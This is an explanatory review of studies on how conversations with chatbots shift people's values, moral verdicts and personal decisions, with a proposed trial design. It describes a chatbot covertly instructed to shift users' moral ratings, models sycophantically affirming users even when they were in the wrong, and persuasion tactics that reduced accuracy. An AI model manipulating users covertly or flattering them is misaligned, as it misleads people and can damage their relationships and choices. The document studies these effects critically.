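To estimate s and r separately, researchers have to measure people just after one session and again just before the next. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. At the start and end, they answered questions about whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. With only these two measurements, researchers can find the total change over the month, but they cannot tell whether it came from a few lasting shifts or from many that mostly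 faded. They also cannot tell how much of the change would remain a month after people stopped.

### How many people a study needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, which they call 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d², or about 16/d²

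The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting an effect of d = 0.8 takes 25 people per group, d = 0.5 takes 64, and d = 0.2 takes 400.

Measuring everyone's values at the start reduces the number of people needed, because researchers can adjust for differences that already existed. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials* (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019) explains that adjusting for the first score multiplies the required sample by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between first and later scores. The paper found an average correlation of 0.50 in 20 health trials, and the Dutch survey described earlier found 0.53 for values measured a year apart. With a correlation of 0.50, the required sample would fall from 400 people to 300, and with 0.70 it would fall to about 200.

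Subtracting the first score from the last is less efficient than adjusting for the first score. It multiplies the sample needed to compare last scores alone by 2 − 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the first and last scores. This saves nothing when ρ is 0.50, and requires more participants than ignoring the first score when ρ is lower. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) also shows that the differences are correlated with the first score, usually negatively. Adjustment accounts for this correlation.

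Testing whether distress makes advice more influential takes far more people. Researchers have to compare the chatbot's effect on upset people with its effect on calm people, and the difference between two effects is harder to estimate than either effect alone. If half the sample is upset, detecting a difference of 0.2 takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of 0.2, or 1,600 per group before any adjustment. Small experiments can't answer this question, even though it matters most for someone in Dana's position.

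### What a questionnaire misses

**Behaviour** can show changes that questionnaires miss. Dana could put reliability first on every form and still stop returning Chris's calls. Researchers can record whether people moved out, how often they saw their family, or how they divided a small sum of money between themselves and a relative. But a decision alone doesn't show that someone's values changed. Dana may stay because she can't afford the rent alone, or leave because of a job offer. Big decisions are also rare, so a study of a few hundred people may include only a handful of break-ups.

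**A partner's report** covers months of ordinary life. Chris would probably notice if Dana had become less willing to change her plans for him, perhaps before she did. But he is also part of the quarrel, so he may describe a reasonable request as selfish. Asking a partner like Ruth's husband could also put the participant in danger. A friend whom the participant chooses is safer to ask and less biased, but sees less of the participant's daily life.

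**Regret** takes time to appear, and it reflects consequences that a questionnaire on the night of the conversation could not capture. But people can regret good decisions that turned out badly, and many never regret bad ones because they get used to their new lives and cannot know how the alternative would have gone. If 20% of people who consulted a chatbot regret what they did, that figure means little without the same figure for a control group.

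**Reflective endorsement** is the only one of these measures in which people judge the influence itself, ideally after seeing the transcript and the results for each group. Even then, approval counts for less than an objection, and people who changed too little may have no opinion.

These measures will sometimes give conflicting results, which can help show how the advice affected someone. For example, if a woman has left her partner and regrets it, but her questionnaire scores have not changed, the advice may have misled her about the facts rather than changed her values.

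### Experimenting on people in distress

So far, researchers studying this question have mostly avoided emotionally vulnerable people. Rahman and colleagues asked participants to advise strangers and left out potentially distressing problems. None of Teng and colleagues' participants reported a past or present mental disorder. These precautions are sensible, but they mean the results come from calm people with nothing at stake.

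The case for going further is that distressed people already get this advice every night from products nobody has tested in this way. Leaving them out of research doesn't protect them from the products. It is also practical to ask them about their values. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* describes a study that gave psychiatric patients a 21-portrait version of the questionnaire.

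The main objection is that a researcher would be risking someone else's relationship. Debriefing can correct a false belief, and a participant can withdraw her data, but neither brings back a partner she has left. Her partner, Chris, hasn't consented to the study, and someone crying at midnight is in a bad position to weigh up a consent form.

These objections rule out only some experiments. Teng and colleagues instructed their chatbot to "subtly influence" people's ratings and never reveal the direction. That is acceptable for opinions about a fictional manager who promotes a relative, but nobody should do it to someone deciding whether to leave her husband. A study that compares kinds of support people might reasonably choose for themselves, such as an ordinary chatbot, a human adviser or writing in a diary, is much easier to defend. Participants can consent in advance, when they are calm,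 and confirm before each session that they still want to take part.

Hiding the study's purpose is harder to justify here than in a laboratory. As a compromise, researchers can tell participants that the study compares how different kinds of support affect them, including their priorities and relationships, without revealing the expected results. This will probably introduce some demand effects, but that is acceptable when real relationships are at stake.

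### A model study

The following trial would combine these measures. Researchers would recruit adults who have a recurring conflict with a partner or relative, screening out anyone who reports violence or suicidal thoughts and offering them help instead. They would randomly assign the rest to one of five activities: discussing the conflict with an ordinary chatbot, discussing it by text with a trained human adviser, reading a fixed AI-written passage about such conflicts, chatting with the same chatbot about something else, or writing about the conflict alone. Neither the chatbot nor the advisers would be instructed to favour staying in the relationship or leaving it.

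Once a week for eight weeks, on whichever evening the conflict is most on their mind, each person rates their distress and then does the assigned activity for twenty minutes.

| When | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Two weeks and one week before the first session | The full PVQ-RR both times, averaged to reduce noise |
| Before and after each session | A short form, in varied order, for a random half of each group |
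| Three months after the last session | The full PVQ-RR, decisions about the relationship, and a report from a friend the participant chose |
| Straight after that | What participants thought the study was testing, then a full explanation, then whether they endorse any change |
| Twelve months after the last session | The full PVQ-RR, regret, and endorsement again |

The short forms give estimates of s and r. Only half of each group fills them in, because answering questions about values every week might change people. Comparing the two halves at three months would show whether it does. Participants get the explanation at three months so that nobody waits a year to learn how the advice may have affected them. The twelve-month results therefore show how much of any shift in values remains after people have heard the explanation.

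The main result compares personal-focus scores at three months, adjusted for starting scores, between the chatbot group and the group that wrote alone. The researchers register this choice in advance so that they cannot later pick the most striking of many comparisons. To detect a difference of d = 0.2, or about 0.17 points, they need 300 people per group. If a fifth drop out, they must start with 375 per group, or 1,875 in all. The human advisers would have to hold 3,000 sessions, or 1,000 hours of conversation, which is expensive but not unreasonable.

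Some people assigned to write alone will ask ChatGPT anyway. The researchers should record this but keep everyone in their assigned group, since removing those people would undo the random assignment. Their use of ChatGPT will make the measured effect somewhat too small. A clinician is on call during sessions, and an independent committee can stop any activity if people assigned to it are coming to more harm than people in the other groups.

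If advice from the chatbot and from humans shifts people's values equally, compared with writing alone, the cause is probably advice in general, and there would be little reason to single out AI. If scores jump after each session but return to their starting level a week later, the main danger is that people make a decision that same night. The most worrying result would be a shift that only the chatbot group still shows at three months, with that group reporting more regret at twelve months than the people who wrote alone.

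## Experiments on moral judgments and value priorities

The experiment by Rahman and colleagues comes closest to that trial, although it lasted only half an hour. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas from Reddit, one after another, each setting a person's own interests against their ties to other people. In the first, someone has been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner likes the city where they live now. In another, a 23-year-old has signed a tenancy agreement two hours away from his family, who depend on him for half the rent and for the care of a younger sibling. In the third, an 18-year-old wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law. After reading each dilemma, participants wrote advice to the person and filled in a short values questionnaire.

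### Chatbots that recommend nothing

Only the second dilemma involved AI. Participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (50 people each), while a control group of 50 read a fixed AI-written passage. The chatbots' instructions named no values and prohibited recommending a decision or arguing for a value. Every chat opened with the same question about what was worth weighing, so the chatbot had no opinion from the participant to agree with.

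The people who chatted still shifted towards personal focus. Compared with the control group, their scores rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini (d = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37). The differences between the three chatbots could easily be due to chance. These shifts are about as large as those in earlier experiments designed to change people's values.

Most of the change came from self-enhancement, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the control group. Before centring, ratings for self-transcendence fell by at most 0.20 points. These participants came to value success and power more, but they did not report caring much less about other people.

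The third dilemma took about six minutes and involved no AI. By the end of it, the chatbot groups differed from the control group by only −0.06 to +0.08 points, but participants had not quite returned to their starting scores. The chatbot groups' scores had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points, and the control group's had risen by 0.11, which accounts for about a third of the narrowing.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest lasting effect. The smallest difference it could reliably detect was 0.37 points, which suggests a margin of error of about 0.26 either way for each of the final figures. The experiment could have missed a lasting shift of 0.1, which would matter to someone who talks to a companion app every night. It is also unclear whether the shift faded with time or because participants had turned to a new problem, while Dana would still be thinking about Chris six minutes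 later.

How much participants liked or trusted the chatbot did not reliably predict how much their values shifted. The advice they wrote shared more words and ideas with their own chatbot's messages than with messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. But Rahman and colleagues did not score which side the advice favoured, so we don't know whether the shift in values changed what participants recommended.

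The biggest limitation is that participants advised strangers, and the researchers did not measure distress. Rahman and colleagues suggest that people might talk longer and disclose more about their own dilemma, which could make the effect larger or more lasting. The effect could also be smaller, because Dana has lived with Chris for six years and knows far more about him than a participant can learn about a stranger from a Reddit post. A chatbot's list of considerations may add little to that knowledge.

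### A chatbot told to change moral ratings

Teng and colleagues instructed their chatbot to push people's moral judgments up or down. Their 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong and 23 years old on average, rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a man loudly telling his wife that the dinner she had cooked tasted awful. Participants discussed four of the acts with the chatbot for five minutes each, and it argued for a lower rating if theirs was high and a higher one if theirs was low. For the other four acts, they had unrelated chats.

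| Ratings | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later | Printed d (straight after; two weeks) | Recalculated d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 | 1.58; 2.27 | 0.79; 0.65 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 | 0.83; 1.05 | 0.61; 0.64 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 | – | – |

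The reported effect sizes are inconsistent with the rest of the results. The paper's overall comparison between persuasion and unrelated chat has a d of 0.18, while the effects in each direction are several times larger. One of those larger effects is given as 2.069 in the abstract and 2.269 in the text.

Many of the figures printed as effect sizes are probably standard deviations. In the stricter direction, ratings rose by 1.48 points over the two weeks. If 2.269 is the standard deviation of those changes, a standard test on 26 people gives t = 1.48 / (2.269/√26) = 3.33. Correcting for three comparisons gives a p-value of 0.008, which matches the paper. The other directional results also fit this explanation.

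Dividing each average change by its standard deviation gives the recalculated column. These effects are medium to large, which is still impressive for five minutes of conversation. But they no longer support the paper's claim that the influence grew stronger over the two weeks, and in the stricter direction d falls slightly.

Some of the two-week change may still be regression to the mean, because each person's first rating determined which way the chatbot argued. The overall index of persuasion is also lopsided, because it counts a fall in a high rating as a success if the chatbot argued about that act, but as a negative change if the chat was unrelated.

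Participants rated single acts, so the experiment measured moral verdicts rather than the "moral values" in the paper's title. The change was also narrow, as participants' ratings of how much punishment each person deserved did not change reliably.

Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots similarly. Together with the ratings in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, this suggests that users' opinions of a chatbot are a poor measure of whether it has influenced them.

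### Chatbots that argue from a moral theory

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to a general value. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a deontological one that reasoned from moral rules and a utilitarian one that reasoned from what produces the best overall outcome.

Participants judged 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten of them the harm brings a greater benefit, and in the other ten it does not. The standard method turns the answers into two scores:

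U = (share of acts rejected when the harm brings no greater benefit) − (share rejected when it does)

D = (share rejected when the harm brings a greater benefit) / (1 − U)

U measures how much a person's judgment depends on outcomes, and D measures how strongly they reject harm when outcomes don't determine the judgment. Someone who rejects nine of the ten pointless harms and five of the ten beneficial ones has a U of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a D of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

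In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone, discussed them a week later with one of the chatbots, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Right after the discussions, those who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored higher on D than the other group (d = 0.90), and those who had talked to the outcome-based chatbot scored higher on U (d = 0.98). Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

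Participants were randomly assigned to chatbots, so regression to the mean cannot explain these differences, though it might in Teng and colleagues' experiment. But Lyu and colleagues used the same 20 dilemmas every time, so participants may have remembered the answers they reached with the chatbot. The experiment also had no group without AI, and 34 of the original 160 participants dropped out.

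A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included people who judged the dilemmas without AI. Everyone then rated 11 policies that the chatbots had not discussed, such as legal euthanasia and mandatory vaccination. The rule-based chatbot raised D, and people with a higher D were less willing to vote for any of the policies. The outcome-based chatbot raised U, but this had no consistent effect on people's views of the policies.

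A real shift in values should carry over to new questions in this way. But the evidence is indirect. It relies on a correlation between D and policy views, and people who score high on D may oppose the policies for other reasons. Participants also rated the policies in the same session, so this experiment cannot show whether the effect on new questions lasts.

These effects lasted two weeks, while the shift in Rahman and colleagues' experiment faded within minutes. One possible reason is that the chatbots in the studies with lasting effects argued for a side. Lyu and colleagues' participants also had about 49 exchanges each, compared with around five in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. But the tests differed too. Participants in Teng's and Lyu's studies answered the same questions again, while those in Rahman's faced new questions and a new dilemma. People can repeat an answer they reached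 through argument two weeks earlier without changing their wider priorities. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need to have a chatbot argue for a value and then test people on new questions weeks later.

### Whether good reasons matter

For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed Americans one of its answers and asked whether they would divert a runaway trolley, or push a stranger in front of it, to save five people.

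People tended to agree with whichever answer they read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. In the case of the stranger, the advice reversed the majority's judgment. Yet 80% said they would have judged the same way without it. The effect is probably exaggerated, because Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who correctly recalled the advice and its source. People who ignored the advice were probably less likely to remember it.

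*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments in the UK that used more ordinary dilemmas. In one, a person has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants rated what the person should do on a 100-point scale, from the selfish choice to the generous one.

In the first experiment, people given selfish advice and people given generous advice ended up about 13 points apart. Participants trusted a philosopher more than ChatGPT, but the same advice persuaded them equally whichever of the two it was attributed to. In the second experiment, some participants first encountered a chatbot that gave absurd answers, such as suggesting interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. They rated this chatbot as far less trustworthy. But when it later gave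 sensible advice about the laptop or a similar dilemma, they followed it as much as other participants did.

All 663 participants in the third experiment received advice to choose the selfish option, but the reasons varied. Some got good reasons, some got only the recommendation and a neutral summary of the dilemma, and some got ridiculous reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the advice, and good reasons were not reliably more persuasive. Ridiculous reasons moved people about 7 points away from the advice.

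Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that "seems good enough". That may be right, but participants could have supplied the reason for taking an extra $100 themselves, since it is obvious and the neutral summary mentioned both prices. A dilemma in which the best arguments are hard to think of would be a better test.

*Justification optional*, a follow-up by Krügel's group with 1,269 people, also found that giving reasons for the advice made no difference, whether it came from a chatbot or a person. In contrast, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) attributes AI's influence partly to reasoned justifications, which make the AI seem unbiased and knowledgeable about ethics. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgment after reading a chatbot's objections, but no group read the same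 objections from a person.

If these results apply to personal advice, Dana's low opinion of a chatbot would not protect her much. She might dismiss it as a mere program and still be swayed by "you should leave", as long as nothing around that advice sounded ridiculous.

### Politics and conspiracy theories

Experiments on political persuasion are far larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

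The most persuasive strategy was to supply facts and evidence. Models told to do this moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own moral values) and deep canvassing (listening without judgment and exchanging personal stories) did worse than that basic instruction. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

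Adapting the message to the individual added only 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. This seems to conflict with an earlier experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had personal information about its opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues tested many more people and compared the same kinds of conversation with and without personal information, so their estimate is probably the better guide for politics.

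A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. If people had one such conversation a month and kept 40% of the effect each time, the total would level off at about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation. Changes in belief about conspiracy theories can last longer. In an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024), which Landes and colleagues describe, short exchanges with ChatGPT reduced belief in them by an average of 20%, and the drop had not changed significantly two months later.

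Newer work suggests that warnings offer little protection. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in which a biased AI writing assistant shifted people's attitudes on social issues even when the researchers warned them. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided whether to change American defence spending. Chatbots that framed the question around particular values changed people's budgets more than a neutral chatbot did, but some people whose own values clashed with the framing became more attached to their original choice.

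There are good reasons to doubt these findings carry over to someone in distress. Facts persuade well in politics partly because most people know little about any given policy. Dana already knows most of the facts about Chris, and the chatbot has only her account. It can still make general claims about relationships, true or false, but it cannot give her 25 checkable facts about him, whereas the most fact-heavy model gave that many in political conversations.

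Personalisation could also matter more in private life. The personal information in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments consisted of a person's initial opinion, the reasons for it, and at most nine details such as age and party. A companion app may have stored months of confessions. It could remind Dana of the night she said she felt invisible, which is a different kind of personalisation from knowing her age and party.

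The durability figures are just as hard to transfer. A political opinion can drift back because little in a person's life depends on it. But if Dana leaves Chris, her circumstances change the next day, and a change of mind that would have faded within days may already have ended the relationship. Distress could also make her more or less open to persuasion, depending on whether she is anxious, angry or ashamed. Multiplying the political results by some factor for vulnerability would be guesswork.

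### The values that models express

The values that a model expresses might help predict the direction of its influence. Rahman and colleagues review many studies in which commercial models' answers resemble those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. People in these countries tend to give more weight to autonomy and achievement, which Rahman and colleagues see as the most plausible starting point for explaining the shift towards personal focus.

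The prediction fails at a finer level. In *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024) gave Schwartz's 57-portrait questionnaire to four models from August 2023, ten times each, and compared the results with human answers that Schwartz and Cieciuch had analysed. All four models' answers gave more weight than people's did to universalism (tolerance, justice and protecting nature) and self-direction, and less to achievement, power and security. If users simply absorbed this profile, their self-enhancement scores should fall, but the scores rose in Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

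PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* describes a study in which models chose altruistic answers more often than people did in dilemmas about cooperation. As the questionnaire also suggested, a user who copied the model would become less focused on personal success.

The models may have changed since 2023. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous moral dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. The questionnaire may also be a poor measure of the values in a model's advice. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues asked each model to describe the personality its creators wanted it to have, and a model that rates wealth low on the questionnaire may still bring up salary first when someone asks about a job offer.

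Another possibility is that the direction depends on where people start. All of Rahman and colleagues' groups began by giving more weight to social values, and after the chats the average scores were slightly on the personal side of zero. A conversation that gave both sides about equal attention might pull people towards the middle. Landes and colleagues' results would fit this, since selfish advice changed people's answers more than generous advice did (22 points against 15), and in the third experiment people started well towards the generous end. The fixed passage also covered both sides and had much less effect, though it added no new considerations to the dilemma. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with people who start on the personal side. If the chats moved them towards social values, the models' own values would be an unlikely explanation.

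The developer's instructions have predicted the direction of a model's influence better than any questionnaire has. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the same GPT-4o model strengthened rule-based judgments with one set of instructions and outcome-based judgments with another. A companion app's hidden instructions, and what it brings up in conversations like Dana's, would therefore be a better guide to which way it might push her than its answers to a values questionnaire.

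## Whether people act on the advice, and how agreement affects their decisions

Most participants in those experiments judged other people's dilemmas, and the researchers did not check what they later did about their own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a trial that checked whether people followed advice about their own problems. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 UK adults and asked each to choose health, careers or relationships as a topic. They randomly assigned about eight in nine to spend 20 minutes discussing a problem of their own with GPT-4o, and the rest to discuss a hobby. Two to three weeks later, about 95% came back and reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

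Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed a hobby, so discussing a problem added about 16 percentage points. The hobby chatbot wasn't instructed to give advice, but it made suggestions anyway, and someone who hears about a good walking route may well try it. More than half therefore report following a chatbot's advice even when little depends on it, though some of them probably misremember or don't like to tell researchers that they ignored it.

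We can't tell from those 16 points how many people acted differently because of the advice. Suppose the chatbot tells 100 poor sleepers to keep their phones out of the bedroom, and 76 do. If 50 of them would have done it anyway, the advice changed what 26 people did. Estimating that number requires a comparison group of people with similar problems who got no advice, which the trial didn't have. The survey of South Korean job seekers has the same problem.

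Giving GPT-4o personal information made people slightly more likely to follow its advice. When it had their background, questionnaire scores and answers to questions about their chosen topic, 77.7% followed the advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. A companion app with months of stored conversations has far more personal information to use, so the effect could be larger there.

People followed advice most often when their problem was moderately severe and least often when it was most severe, though 62% of those with the most severe problems still followed it. A language model graded how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and these stakes had no clear relation to whether people followed it. Luettgau and colleagues worry that people don't become more careful as the stakes rise. That may be true of a job application or a difficult talk with a sister,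 but we know little about how people respond when a chatbot advises them to divorce. The top category on the scale, which covers decisions such as marriage and divorce, was so small that the researchers left seven people out of a chart because they could not calculate a reliable average.

The advice did not make people feel better than talking about a hobby did. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of wellbeing than people who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. In every group, roughly 6% to 8% got noticeably worse on short tests of depression and anxiety. The early dip is weak evidence against the advice, because spending 20 minutes on a health worry would lower most people's mood whoever they talked to. The lack of any later benefit is more disappointing, though it is a lot to expect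 from one conversation.

These results come from a fairly safe setting. Participants were members of the general public, not people in crisis, and a filter replaced any reply that looked harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such reply.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Advice that people follow this readily could do harm if it mostly tells them what they want to hear. Myra Cheng, a computer scientist, began studying this problem after learning that undergraduates were using AI to draft break-up texts (Stanford, 2026). In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models three collections of text and counted how often the replies affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

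| What the models read | Models affirmed | People affirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | 87% | 39% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 51% | 0% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature | 47% | No figure |

The paper, published in *Science*, reports that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The 49 appears to be a gap in percentage points, because it is the average of 48 (87 minus 39), 51 and 47. A 49% relative increase would have put the models' rate on general requests at 58% (39 × 1.49), but their rate was 87%, more than twice the human rate of 39%. A relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, because the human rate is zero.

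That zero comes from how Cheng and colleagues chose the posts. They took only those where Reddit users had agreed that the author was in the wrong, so any approval from a model counts as excess. The models' approval rate of about half is still striking, but ordinary advisers would sometimes approve too.

The 87% is the share of favourable verdicts among replies to general requests that either approved or disapproved. For a typical model, only about 885 of the 3,027 replies did either, so the figure doesn't mean that a chatbot would approve of 87% of the things people ask about.

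### What happens when a chatbot says the user is right

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict based on one of the Reddit posts and read either a reply that affirmed their behaviour or one that agreed with Reddit's verdict against them. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their past and discussed it with an agreeable or a disapproving chatbot for eight turns. Everyone rated, from 1 to 7, how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

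In the imagined conflicts, people who read the agreeable reply rated themselves 2.0 and 1.5 points more in the right than people who read the disapproving one. They were also 1.5 and 1.0 points less willing to make repairs. The differences were smaller for people's own conflicts, at 1.0 point for being in the right and 0.5 for willingness to make repairs. Estimated from the reported margins of error, these two smaller differences correspond to effect sizes of roughly 0.6 and 0.25.

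The researchers also examined what participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. 75% apologised or admitted fault after the disapproving replies, compared with 50% after the agreeable ones. Writing a message is closer to behaviour than giving a rating, but nobody had to send it. The agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

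People trusted a reply more when they were told it came from a human and not an AI, but it did not affect their judgment more strongly. A warmer, more human style did not change the reply's effect on their judgment either. Landes and colleagues had also found that the same advice was equally persuasive whether people thought it came from ChatGPT or a philosopher.

Being "in the right" is a moral verdict on one's own behaviour, and apologising is a decision, so neither rating measures a general value.

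A more serious limitation is that every participant heard from an AI that took a side. In the imagined conflicts, the researchers had instructed the comparison AI to be critical but polite, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. People who discussed their own conflicts rated themselves about 5.2 after the agreeable chatbot and 4.2 after the disapproving one. If similar people who talked to nobody would have said 5.2, the agreeable chatbot had no effect and the disapproving one made people doubt themselves, but if they would have said 4.2, the agreeable chatbot caused the entire difference. We can't tell from this experiment which is closer to the truth.

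Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version of the chatbot, because participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. They also matched the agreeable chatbot's approval rate to those of leading commercial products. The experiments are therefore a good guide to what might change if a company replaced its current chatbot with a much more critical one, but they can't show that using the current one is worse than not asking at all.

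Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Cheng and Lee, have since tested a neutral version. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, mainly reports on three weeks of repeated conversations, but it also describes an experiment with 1,099 people about conflict scenarios. After one conversation, people who had talked to a sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more than people who had talked to a neutral one, and they were no worse at taking the other person's perspective.

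The team made its AI neutral by having a model write a reply and then removing any validating language in a second step. If the participants were split evenly between two versions, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.17, so it would probably have detected a difference as large as those in the earlier experiments. But it measured different outcomes from those experiments. People may become surer of their own behaviour without blaming the other person more, and someone may understand why her brother is hurt and still not want to apologise.

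### Advice that moved people away from their first leaning

Economists have tested sycophantic advice on a much wider range of decisions and included people who received no advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30. In one, participants had $3 and chose how much to send to a stranger, who would probably receive double that amount. Others involved dividing prize money between the winner and loser of a contest, investing savings, estimating a tax bill or stating a price for two bags of coffee.

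Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, they were then randomly assigned to go straight to their final choice, talk it over for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or talk to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It tended to agree with and flatter users in all 30 tasks, and on average 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. With the additional instructions, that share rose to 77%.

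If such advice makes people more extreme, those leaning towards a high choice should go higher, and those leaning towards a low choice should go lower. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore measured the change in the distance between the two groups:

change in distance = (effect on people leaning high) − (effect on people leaning low)

Without any chat, the groups' choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot changed this distance by −0.113 − 0.103, or about −0.22 standard deviations, closing about a fifth of the gap. The more sycophantic chatbot changed it by only −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

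The ordinary chatbot brought choices closer together in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the evidence was reasonably clear in only ten. The effect was about as large in moral tasks as in others, and only the price for coffee showed some sign of the opposite. Of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

Advice that favours someone's leaning can move them away from it, most likely because they have already thought of the reasons on their own side. Suppose a man is leaning towards keeping the $3, and the chatbot gives him three reasons to keep it and two to share it. If he had already thought of the reasons to keep it but not the reasons to share it, he hears new reasons only for sharing. The chatbot's information also seems to have been useful, because people made somewhat smaller errors in tasks with a correct answer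 (by 0.12 standard deviations).

Another possibility is that people reconsidered simply because they spent three more minutes on the question. Conlon and Schwardmann reject this partly because the more sycophantic chats did not bring people closer together. That argument is incomplete, since extra thought could have moved people towards the middle while the flattery moved them back out. Their stronger evidence is that the effect was no larger in tasks where people tended to deliberate for longer.

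### Chatbots and human advisers

Human advisers also tell people what they want to hear, so a chatbot's sycophancy matters most where it exceeds theirs. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) object that the human replies in the *Science* study came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people expect arguments. They arranged live conversations instead. Participants in a lottery for £97 decided how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with a chatbot, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided alone. The analysis covered 572 people, including the human advisers.

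The chatbot affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, and the human advisers did so in 47%. This 40-point gap is close to the 48-point gap that Cheng's team found for general requests for advice, so the objection about Reddit seems to matter less than one might expect, at least where nobody has done anything wrong. Even the human advisers openly challenged the plan in only 3% of conversations, and the chatbot never did.

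Participants rated the chatbot as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, with effect sizes above 0.9. The chatbot also wrote more, about 525 words per conversation compared with about 65 for the human advisers. Yet average donations were similar, at £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically reliable.

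Maier and colleagues' conclusion that neither kind of advice changed behaviour is too strong. By a rough calculation from their figures, the chatbot could have lowered the average donation by as much as £10 or raised it by £1. The average might also have stayed the same if agreement made generous people more generous and reluctant people more reluctant. The comparison with human advice is less reliable because only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human.

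The experiment also shows how much users can shape the advice. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. In the conversations with participants where it suggested an amount, the average was £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. A model's answers to a values questionnaire may therefore predict its influence poorly, because no user is shaping those answers.

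Other research on incentivised decisions has had mixed results. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment by Leib and colleagues in which advice to be dishonest made people less honest, whether it came from AI or a person. They also cite one by Babin and Chauhan in which people behaved more generously after human advice than after AI advice. Both experiments mainly concerned one-way advice rather than conversation.

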